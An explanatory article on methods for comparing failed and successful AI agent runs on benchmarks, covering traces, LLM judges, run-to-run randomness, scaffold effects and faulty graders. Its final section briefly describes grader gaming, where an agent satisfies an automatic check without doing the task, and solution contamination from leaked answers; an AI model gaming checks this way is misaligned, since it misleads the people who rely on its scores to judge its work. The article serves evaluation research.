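# Comparing failed and successful AI agent runs with LLM judges and trace queries

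## What is in an agent's run, and why does a pass rate not explain failure?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for each, and usually publish only the pass rate, the share of attempts that passed. The pass rate can be used to rank agents, but it doesn't show why an agent failed a particular task. To find out why, researchers compare the records of a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. A benchmark can produce many thousands of these records, so other language models now do much of the reading. This comparison is a form of log analysis, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines as the systematic study of what went into an agent,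 what it did and what it produced.

### The parts of a run

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (some papers use "harness" or "framework"), gives it instructions, passes its commands to a computer and feeds the results back. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are scaffolds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together. A run, or trial, is one attempt by one agent at one task. A trace is the full record of a run, including its messages, commands and tool outputs. Many papers call it a "transcript" or "trajectory".

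A small invented example shows what a trace holds. It follows the format of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment) and a test script, as Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page describes. Suppose the instruction is to count the requests in a web server's logs that ended in error 500, and to write the number into a file named answer.txt. The agent's run goes like this:

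| Step | What the agent does | What the computer returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the log folder | `access.log`, `access.log.1`, `access.log.2.gz` |
| 2 | Searches all three files with `grep`, a text search command | 41 matches, 17 matches, 0 matches |
| 3 | Writes 58 into answer.txt | Nothing |
| 4 | Reports that it has counted 58 errors and stops | |

The third file is a compressed archive, so a plain text search finds nothing in it. The correct total is 93. When the run ends, an outcome grader (here the test script) opens answer.txt, finds 58 and marks the run as failed. The grader checks the state the agent left behind and ignores the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. In a second run of the invented task, the agent uses `zgrep`, which also searches compressed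 files. It gets 41, 17 and 35, writes 93 and passes.

Step 2 of the trace explains the failure, but the score doesn't show any of this. An LLM judge is a language model that reads a trace and returns a verdict, a label or an explanation. Given the failed trace, a judge might answer that the agent searched a compressed file as plain text and took the zero for a real count. Researchers usually give the judge a rubric, which is a set of written instructions on what counts as the behaviour they are looking for. The judge's explanation is a hypothesis, and both it and the grader's mark can be wrong.

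Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's instructions may come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model provider, so even establishing what the agent saw takes some work. A run may last a few tool calls or thousands of steps, and some agents hand parts of the job to sub-agents.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A pass or fail mark leaves out nearly all of the record of an agent's run. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that get the same failing score, one because of a minor syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of a project's saved work.

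Two agents can also have nearly the same pass rate on a whole benchmark but work differently. Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July 2026, has 74 difficult tasks. Terminal-Bench reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4% of trials in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 33.8% in Claude Code. Terminal-Bench also plotted every trial by its number of steps and its output tokens, which are the words or pieces of words the model writes. Fable 5 wrote more tokens and took fewer steps than Sol. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists higher scores for newer models on the revised task set, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

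On this limited evidence, neither writing more nor acting more goes with a higher score. The same plot includes two weaker models, Opus 4.8, which shares Fable 5's habits, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which shares Sol's. These two also tie, at about 21%.

The contrast also depends on the setting. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold, and the pattern can reverse in another setting. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed software-repair runs in which OpenAI's Sol acted less than Anthropic's Opus 5. Sol, working in a generic scaffold at medium reasoning effort, averaged 12.8 actions per run, while Opus 5 averaged 47.6 at high effort.

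How tokens are counted matters too. On a sister benchmark of scientific tasks, the same two models nearly tied again (22.4% for Sol, 21.4% for Fable 5). Terminal-Bench reports that Fable 5 used fewer tokens in total than Sol, 6.4 billion against 8.4 billion, yet cost more than three times as much. With 70 tasks and three trials of each, 6.4 billion tokens is roughly 30 million per trial. A total that large must include the text a model rereads at each step, so an agent that takes many short steps accumulates a large total while writing little.

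Badertdinov and Golubev show that agents with nearly equal solve rates often work differently. From 143,209 traces, they took every pair of agents that shared a scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 common tasks. They compared the resulting 60 pairs on six measures of workflow, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code and the number of times the agent ran tests. All 60 pairs differed detectably on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three.

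Some differences between agents would appear by chance, because each agent varies from run to run. To measure this, Badertdinov and Golubev split a single agent's repeated runs into two halves and compared them as if they were different agents. The halves differed on three or more measures in fewer than 1% of splits, so chance is a poor explanation for the differences between real pairs. They acknowledge that two agents with equal totals may have solved different tasks, so some of the contrast could come from one agent struggling where the other succeeded. In selected cases, though, large differences remained even on tasks that both agents solved in all five runs.

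### Why people cannot simply read the traces

The obvious remedy is to read what the agents did, which works well for a dozen short runs but quickly becomes impractical when there are more runs or longer ones. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that the British government institute's own tests produced thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. Longer tasks produce far more text. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for analysing agent runs, notes that a single trace can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

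A trace of 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words, which takes roughly ten hours to read. Terminal-Bench 3.0's plot contains 265 trials for Fable 5 alone. If all of them were that long, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read them. If they were a tenth as long, it would still take over six weeks. Research collections are even larger. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) covers 153,990 traces, most of them from 21 models that each attempted 1,320 tasks five times.

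Simple rules can process that volume. Badertdinov and Golubev sorted the commands in their traces with a pattern-matching program that used no language model. Such a program can detect whether an agent ran a search, and how often. It could not easily detect that the zero in the invented trace was suspicious, because that takes some understanding of the task and of what the file name implies. LLM judges fill this gap. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model too unreliable to complete a long task may still be able to read a trace of one competently, since looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but it only compares the difficulty of the two tasks and doesn't show how often judges are right.

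### Why the same agent passes and then fails

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which in theory should make every run identical. In practice, small rounding differences, caused for instance by how a server batches its requests, can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. The model then continues from a different text, so it may issue a different command, get a different output and build on that.

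Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, with ten runs per task for each configuration of model, scaffold and temperature. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

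In one of their cases, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B attempted the same change to Django, a web framework written in Python. The temperature was 0, and the runs matched for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. The file was the right one, but the agent inserted its code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second agent searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and passed.

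This variation makes agents harder to rank, but it is very useful for explaining failure because it supplies failed and successful runs with the same task, model and scaffold. In figures from Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, in one of the two scaffolds, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. An estimated 37% of tasks therefore had at least one pass and at least one failure in five runs. For a stronger model, Devstral-2, the same subtraction gives 27%. All the models in that study are small or old by late-2026 standards, and better agents will leave fewer tasks with mixed results on the same benchmark. However, benchmark makers counter this by removing tasks that have become too easy. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed two tasks because all the latest models solved them in five out of five attempts.

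Contested tasks are easy to find in published results. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, holds results by task and agent, and one of its tasks asks the agent to configure a web server. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed three of five runs on this task, for an average score of 0.60, and none of the five ended in a technical error. The same model passed all five runs in a different scaffold, Terminus 2. A gap of two runs in five could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that the scaffold made the difference. The passes and failures within Claude Code are better to compare with each other because they share the same set-up.

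### Four operations and three questions

Explaining failures from traces takes four steps. The researcher first chooses which failed runs to compare with which successful ones. LLM judges then read the traces and write down what they find. The third step is to group their explanations, which can run to thousands, into a manageable set of recurring failure patterns. Finally, the researcher tests a suspected cause by counting how often it appears in failed and in passed runs, or by intervening in the runs. Software can do much of the routine work. Transluce's *Docent Agent* documentation describes a typical investigation as comparing two model versions' scores, finding where one got worse and reading the failing traces.

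The results of this work answer three different questions, and confusion between them is probably the easiest mistake to make in the field.

- **What happened?** In the invented run, the agent searched a compressed file as plain text and added the resulting zero to its total. Anyone can check this against the trace.
- **What goes with failure?** One trace cannot answer this. Suppose that, over 100 runs of the task, 38 of the 40 agents that used the plain search failed, and only 9 of the 60 that used `zgrep`. The plain search then clearly goes with failure.
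- **What caused the failure?** This asks what would have happened if the agent had done something else at that point and everything before it had stayed the same.

Even the lopsided count in the example doesn't establish the cause. Agents that notice a compressed file may be more careful in general, and they may succeed because of their care at some other step. A failed run may also have a second fault. If the agent had also saved its answer in the wrong folder, it would have failed even with the right search command. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

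In the Django case, the traces establish that the two runs differed in their wording and their searches, and that one run failed. They don't establish Bjarnason and colleagues' claim that the difference at token 94 cascades into opposite outcomes. The failing agent had found the correct file, and its run failed because it misplaced an edit some steps later. The narrow search may have led to that mistake by leaving the agent with a poorer view of the code, or the agent may have been liable to misplace the edit anyway. To find out, one would have to restart the agent many times from just before the search and many times from just after it, and compare how often it passes.

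## Which runs should be compared with which?

A researcher could compare the failed run in the invented log-counting task with the same agent's success on an easier task or on a second attempt, or with a success by another company's model in a different scaffold. Any difference between the two runs could explain the failure, so a pair with fewer differences leaves fewer possible explanations. The table shows the five common pairings.

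| Pairing | What stays the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent across tasks | Model, scaffold | Task and its difficulty, chance |
| Different agents on one task | Task | Model, scaffold, settings, chance |
| One model in several scaffolds, on one task | Task, model | Prompts, tools, handling of memory, chance |
| One scaffold with several models, on one task | Task, scaffold | Everything about the models, chance |
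| Repeated runs of one agent on one task | Task, model, scaffold | Chance and whatever follows from it |

Comparing repeated runs of the same agent on the same task leaves the fewest possible explanations for why one failed and another succeeded. But repeated runs cost more, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that most researchers run an agent only once per task. Many studies have therefore compared less closely matched runs, which can reverse a result.

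### Why failed runs look longer

Earlier studies found that agents' failed runs are longer than their successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) reported gaps of 12.6% to 82.5%, depending on the agent. The comparison pooled tasks of different difficulty, so the gap may partly reflect harder tasks. A developer who overlooks this might take a long run as a sign that the agent has lost its way, and stop it early.

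*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested the finding on 9,374 traces from 19 agents. The traces came from public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a real bug in an open-source Python project. The agents combined 14 models with eight scaffolds and solved between 15.1% and 79.2% of the tasks. Apart from a few missing runs, every agent attempted every task once, so the data can be used to compare one agent's runs across tasks or different agents' runs on the same task.

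A contested task has both passed and failed runs in the data. Of the 500 tasks, 416 were contested. Every agent failed another 55 and passed the remaining 29.

Mehtiyev and Assunção set out two procedures, which work for any measure *m* of a run, such as its number of steps. Approach A fixes the agent:

1. Put one agent's passed runs, on all tasks, in one group and its failed runs in another. Skip the agent if either group has fewer than five runs.
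2. Calculate Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher *m* than a randomly chosen passed run, minus the chance of the opposite.
3. Repeat for every agent, and count the agents for which δ is significantly above or below zero.

Approach B fixes the task:

1. Take one contested task *t*, and separate the runs that passed it from the runs that failed it.
2. Calculate the within-task difference: Δ(*t*) = mean of *m* over the failed runs of *t* − mean of *m* over the passed runs of *t*.
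3. Repeat for every contested task. Report the average Δ(*t*), the share of tasks on which it is positive, and a paired significance test.

If *m* is the number of steps, a positive δ or Δ(*t*) means that failed runs were longer. Under Approach A, failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, which confirmed the earlier finding. The gap ranged from 14.0% for GPT-5 in the scaffold OpenHands to 111.9% for a small open model in SWE-agent. Approach B gave the opposite result. On the same task, agents that passed took 44.0 steps on average and those that failed took 39.6. Passing runs were longer on 263 of the 416 contested tasks (63%).

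A small invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose agents make ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one:

| | Passed runs | Failed runs | Failed minus passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 9 runs, 20 steps each | 1 run, 15 steps | −5 |
| Hard task | 2 runs, 60 steps each | 8 runs, 50 steps each | −10 |
| Both pooled | 11 runs, average 27.3 | 9 runs, average 46.1 | +18.8 |

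On each task, the passing runs are longer than the failing ones. When the two tasks are pooled, the failing runs are longer on average, with passes averaging (9 × 20 + 2 × 60) / 11 = 27.3 steps and failures (1 × 15 + 8 × 50) / 9 = 46.1. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens because most passes come from the easy task, where every run is short, and most failures come from the hard one, where runs are longer. In the real data, all 19 agents also took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved.

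Recent work still compares failed and solved runs on different tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the median failed run contains 1.6 to 2.0 times as many written tokens as the median solved run by the same model in the same scaffold. They conclude that failed runs kept going rather than gave up. That may be right, but the failed runs could just as well be longer because their tasks were harder.

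Approach B also does not show that longer runs succeed because they are longer. Comparing runs on the same task controls for difficulty, but the agents still differ. Suppose that, on one task, five runs by strong agents take 50 steps each and four pass, while five runs by weak agents take 30 steps each and one passes. The passing runs then average 46 steps and the failing runs 34, although length makes no difference within either group. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that length reflects both the difficulty of the task and the capability of the agent. Separating the two would take repeated runs of each agent on each task, which they did not have.

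### Reading first and testing more

Because length gave contradictory results, Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the kind and order of an agent's actions instead. A rule-based program gave each step one of 13 codes based on both the action and its result, so a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error get different codes. They then correlated each agent's average behavior with its solve rate.

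Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of +0.68). Claude Opus 4.5 first edited at step 9.4 on average, while the much weaker Claude 3 Opus edited immediately. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps on edits solved fewer tasks (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, meaning tests and scripts that check the fix, solved more (+0.50), although the Doubao model in the Trae scaffold solved 78% of the tasks with only 0.1% of its steps spent on validation.

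Two 32-step runs of the same task went differently. Kimi K2, in the scaffold CodeSweep, browsed the code first, tried several fixes that failed, and then got a test to pass. GPT-4, in SWE-agent, edited the code at step 1 and then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end.

The correlations don't establish that telling every agent to read first and test more would help, because they compare 19 agents that differ in much more than these habits. A newer model may both read before it edits and write better fixes. On a task that needed a one-line change, GPT-4 found the right file and then made 28 edits that broke the syntax, so reading more at the start would probably not have helped.

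Mehtiyev and Assunção also plotted six agents' habits against the size of the correct fix and found almost no change from simple tasks to complex ones, which makes the habits a poor explanation for individual failures. Claude 3 Opus, for example, edited straight away on every task, including those it solved, so this habit cannot explain why it failed the others.

Comparisons within a single model give somewhat better evidence that validation helps. Dan and colleagues ran three models in each of three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. After they controlled for scaffold, programming language and run length, testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of passing for each model. So the link isn't only due to better models testing more. Task difficulty could still explain it, because agents may be more likely to reach a final test on easy tasks.

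### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

A researcher could safely pair runs from different scaffolds if the scaffold barely affected results. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model matters much more than the scaffold. Solve rates spanned 51.5 percentage points across six models in SWE-agent and 31.5 points across six in OpenHands. With the model held fixed, solve rates differed across scaffolds by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

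They also measured outcome agreement, the share of tasks that two agents both pass or both fail. Agents using the same model in different scaffolds agreed on 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85% to 88% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5. Agents using different models in the same scaffold agreed on 47% to 88%.

Part of this contrast comes from differences in solve rates. In SWE-agent, the best model solved 66.6% of tasks and the worst solved 15.1%, so the two could agree on at most 48.5% of tasks, even if the best model solved everything the worst one did. The low end of the range therefore mostly reflects how much better some models are than others. At the high end, two different models in OpenHands agreed on 88% of tasks, as often as Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with itself across scaffolds. A fairer test would compare only agents with similar solve rates.

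Experiments that test every model with every scaffold avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict. In the nine combinations that Dan and colleagues tested, the task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether runs passed, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. They attributed most of the rest, 65.0% of the total, to variation between runs of the same task. However, each combination attempted each task only once, so that 65.0% also includes any tendency of a particular model to fail a particular task. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pooled scores from many benchmarks, likewise reports that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects.

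By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance in scores as models did. But the models in that experiment performed similarly, and changing the model within any one scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5.0 points. Mehtiyev and Assunção's models ranged from very weak to very strong. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which models and scaffolds each study included, so neither ratio should be taken as a general fact about agents.

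The effect of a scaffold can also depend on the model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in four scaffolds, with four runs per task. On 45 software-repair tasks, MiniMax M3 passed 30.6% of runs in Codex and 62.8% in OpenCode. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview passed 36.1% and 32.2%, so it did better than MiniMax M3 in Codex but worse in OpenCode. The sample is small, but MiniMax M3's 32-point difference between scaffolds is unlikely to be due to chance.

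Pairs of runs that share only a model can also mislead whoever reads the traces, because much of what a judge would notice is just a difference in tools. Badertdinov and Golubev found that in Claude Code, Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with the scaffold's own editing tool. In a generic scaffold, that share was only 37.0%, and the model used shell commands and scripts more.

Zhang and colleagues found a more serious false lead. On ClawMark, a benchmark of simulated workflows that last several days, Kimi K2.7 scored about 70 out of 100 in OpenCode but 12 in Codex and 12 in Pi, another scaffold. In 40.5% of the Pi runs and 6.75% of the Codex runs, the model announced an action in its reasoning but then took none. This never happened in OpenCode, but it explains very little of the gap, because within Pi and within Codex, the runs with this fault scored less than 1.3 points below the runs without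 it.

### Same task and scaffold, different models

Developers often have to compare two models in the same scaffold, for instance to find out why a new model fails tasks that the old one passed. But the runs will then reflect every difference between the models, including their knowledge, skill and habits, and many of these differences don't affect the outcome.

Badertdinov and Golubev report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same generic scaffold, each passed all five attempts at a repair task named pypsa-1653. Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs per attempt, while Sol averaged 15.0 actions and 3.4 test runs. If Sol had failed one attempt, a judge comparing that trace with one from Opus 5 might well have blamed the small number of test runs, even though Sol runs about that many when it passes.

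These habits are distinctive enough to identify an agent. Badertdinov and Golubev profiled 111 agents using eight measures of how they work, such as how often they switch between kinds of action. The measures excluded results and the number of actions. They calculated each agent's profile on half of the code projects and looked for the closest match among profiles from the other half. The closest match was the same agent 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Some of this success may be because agents attempted different tasks. Even so, a judge that compares one model's failure with another's success will find many differences that would exist even if both had passed.

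When two models are closely related, fewer differences between them could explain why one succeeds more often. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces by hand from three models that had the same tools in ten scenarios, such as extracting lines from a file or querying a database. Each model ran each scenario 30 times, with file names and data that changed from run to run. DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable of the three. Roig attributes this to its later training rather than its size, because an earlier model, DeepSeek V3, has the same architecture and scored lower on the full benchmark. This comparison is better evidence for the effect of training than a comparison with the other two models, Granite 4 Small and Llama 4 Maverick, which differ from DeepSeek V3.1 in size, architecture and training.

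### Repeated runs of one agent

When the same agent passes a task on one attempt and fails it on another, task difficulty and the model's general ability can't explain the difference. The settings have to match too, so runs of the same model at different reasoning effort levels should be treated as runs of different agents. Badertdinov and Golubev found that raising the reasoning effort of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from its lowest to its highest tested level increased the average run length from 31.3 to 54.4 actions. The share of runs in which the agent looked over its changes after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

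Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent is able to do something it failed to do in one of them. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps omitted in failed runs were carried out by the same model in another run of the same task. Lack of ability is a poor explanation for omitting those steps.

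*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used repeated runs to look for a general cause of failure. In its data, from the Toolathlon benchmark, 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using tools such as calendars, files and databases. To score a run, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs of the same task by models from other families. The score was the number of tools the run shared with this list, divided by the number that appeared in either. For example, a run that used three of the four tools on the list and one other tool would score 3/5 = 0.6.

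Passing runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The gap is small, and the passing run had the higher score in only 59.8% of cases. Lee presents the gap as causal evidence, assuming that the runs differ only through random token choice. That claim is too strong, because random token choice makes the runs alike at the start but doesn't assign tools at random. Whatever led an agent to pick an unusual tool may also have led it to fail.

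The timing is another reason for doubt. The gap between passes and failures was indistinguishable from zero halfway through the runs and became clear only towards the end. Lee interprets this as a gradual drift away from the usual path. But an agent that is already failing may try unusual tools, or stop before it reaches the usual last ones, so the odd choice of tools could be a result of the failure. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could cause both the tool choices and the failure, and proposes branching runs partway through as a direct test.

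A single run per agent and task, as in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, cannot show whether a difference between agents is real or due to luck. If two agents each have an even chance of passing a task, one will pass and the other fail half the time. Anyone who then reads both traces to learn what the better agent did will be explaining a difference in ability that doesn't exist. The agreement figures have the same problem, because nobody knows how often each agent would have agreed with itself on a second attempt. Mehtiyev and Assunção list the single run among their study's limitations.

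### What within-task comparison discards

Tasks that always pass or always fail have no pairs of failed and successful runs to compare, so they can't show what separates success from failure. For repeated runs of one agent, this excludes most of the data. In Lee's study, 65.0% of model-task combinations failed all three runs and 12.5% passed all three, leaving 22.5% with mixed results. The mixed share was 28.0% in *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software tasks, and 30.6% in *AeroCopilotBench*, also over three runs. With eight runs per task, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results on 45 of 150 tasks.

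Running each task more times recovers some of the tasks that lacked either a pass or a failure to compare. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs include at least one pass and one failure is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an agent that passes nine times in ten, this is 27% with three runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Similarly, "always fails" only means that the agent failed every run made so far. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of success will fail three runs in a row 73% of the time.

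Pairing runs from different agents wastes much less. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, 83% of tasks were contested, because the 19 agents differ so much in ability that they seldom all get the same result. They point out that this label depends on which agents are in the sample, and that one stronger agent could make some of the 55 unsolved tasks contested. With the best current agents, failures are scarce. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code failed only four of the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues tested. Another agent solved each of those four, so every failure can be paired with a success, but four tasks are too few to reveal a pattern.

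Developers may most want to understand the tasks that every agent fails, but these tasks have no successful run to compare against. Mehtiyev and Assunção instead compared the strongest agents' fixes with the human developers' own on 12 of the 55 unsolved tasks, chosen because the correct fix was small and confined to one file. The agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10, but in 10 of the 12 it misjudged where in the program to solve the problem or how far the fix should reach.

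One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, a chart's resolution doubled each time a user saved and reloaded it. The developers changed three lines so that the program saved the original value. The agent instead edited four other files to try to stop the screen software from doubling the resolution. No successful run existed to show the simpler fix, so a within-task comparison would have missed this failure.

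## Can the pass and fail marks be trusted?

All the comparisons described so far assume the outcome grader's marks are correct. If the grader rejected a correct solution, a judge that compares the run with a passing one will explain a failure that never happened. If the grader accepted a wrong or copied solution, the judge will treat a bad run as an example of success.

False failures also matter more as agents improve. Suppose a grader rejects 3% of correct solutions. An agent that really solves 50 of 100 tasks will have one or two false failures alongside 50 real ones. An agent that really solves 95 will have about three false failures and five real ones, so more than a third of its failed runs will be grader errors.

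A grader that rejects every solution does little harm to a within-task comparison, because the task has no passing runs to compare with the failed ones. A grader that accepts some correct solutions and rejects others is more misleading, because its task looks like any other task with mixed results.

### Broken tasks and environments

In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) described using an early version of Transluce's tool to find faults in InterCode, a set of beginners' hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string of text. OpenAI's GPT-4o had attempted each of 79 tasks five times and passed 68.6% of the runs. Docent's language models read the traces and grouped the reasons the agent got stuck. In many traces, the agent called programs that its container lacked. Meng and colleagues installed eight command-line programs and six Python libraries, turned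 on network access and ran the tasks again. GPT-4o then passed 78% of the runs.

The packages and network access changed at the same time, and at least one task depended on network access, so the rerun can't separate their effects. In its short announcement, Transluce attributes the rise to the packages alone.

Eleven tasks still had no pass in five runs. Meng and colleagues checked these by hand and found that four were broken. Two had the wrong answer on file, in one case because an internet address had changed owner after the task was written. The other two required the agent to look at an image, which the scaffold didn't allow.

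Faulty tests are harder to notice than missing programs, because nothing in the trace looks wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the instructions never mentioned and so rejected working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't ask for. These percentages cover only tasks that o3 often failed. The flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 362 of which OpenAI did not audit.

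In one flawed task, from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the instructions. An agent that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails. If another agent happened to choose the right name, a judge could easily attribute its success to better planning or testing. The 55 tasks that no agent solved in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study also come from this benchmark, so some may have been close to impossible.

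OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Some have tests that are too thin and let incomplete fixes pass.

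Repairing a benchmark's tasks can change agents' scores substantially. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ran 19 agents on both versions. The average pass rate on one task, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80%, mostly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. On another, overfull-hbox, it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the old grader had no correct reference to compare the output with and had passed bad work.

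Repairing the tasks barely changed the order of the agents, but it affected their scores unevenly. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over seven points more than the general trend predicted, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Buchanan and colleagues note that most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents had little to gain from a fair grader. Part of the gap between two models' scores may therefore come from the tests.

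### Is the scaffold itself broken?

A large score gap between two scaffolds on the same task is a useful warning that some marks may be wrong. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. A METR researcher looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex scored far lower, and read those traces by hand to check whether METR had connected the scaffold incorrectly. The researcher found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained line breaks or spaces, and re-marked those runs.

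After the correction, METR found no significant difference between the scaffolds. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% with GPT-5.

The researcher checked for technical faults only where Claude Code and Codex had done badly, so re-marking could only raise their scores. This bias in their favour doesn't undermine METR's conclusion that they were no better than its own scaffolds, but a finding that they were better would have been hard to trust.

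### Crashes and time limits

A run can also fail because the computer stops it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which only the computing resources changed. When the system killed any container that exceeded the task's stated limits, 5.8% of runs ended in an infrastructure error. That share fell to 2.1% with three times the stated resources and to 0.5% with no cap. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strict limits.

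The crashed runs are not a random sample, so throwing them out could skew the comparison. Tripling the resources prevented most of the crashes but changed the pass rate by no more than chance would. Anthropic concludes that most of the agents that crashed under the strict limits would have failed anyway.

Some crashes also result from the agent's choices. On the statistics task bn-fit-modify, some models start by installing many data-science libraries and, under tight memory limits, run out of memory before writing any code. Others do the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. Whether the crash is an infrastructure fault or a bad decision depends on whether the memory limit was meant to be part of the task, and benchmark documentation often leaves that unclear.

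Time limits raise the same problem on a larger scale. In their analysis of failures, Buchanan and colleagues kept a run only if it passed, finished with a wrong answer or ran out of time. This rule removed about 27% of all trials. They kept timeouts because a timeout is partly the agent's result, and because the grader still marks whatever the agent left behind. Of the graded timeouts, 11.8% passed.

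More than half of all failed runs on the repaired benchmark were timeouts. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, although different models ran in each. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the scaffold Terminus-2, and most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues made the limit 32 times longer. A judge that read one of the Terminus-2 timeouts might criticise the agent's plan when the agent mainly needed more time. The Terminal-Bench project reports that version 4.0 gives every task the same eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

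### Passes from leaked answers

An agent may find the solution to a public benchmark task online instead of working it out. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this solution contamination. They distinguish it from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. In both cases, the pass mark doesn't reflect what the benchmark is meant to measure.

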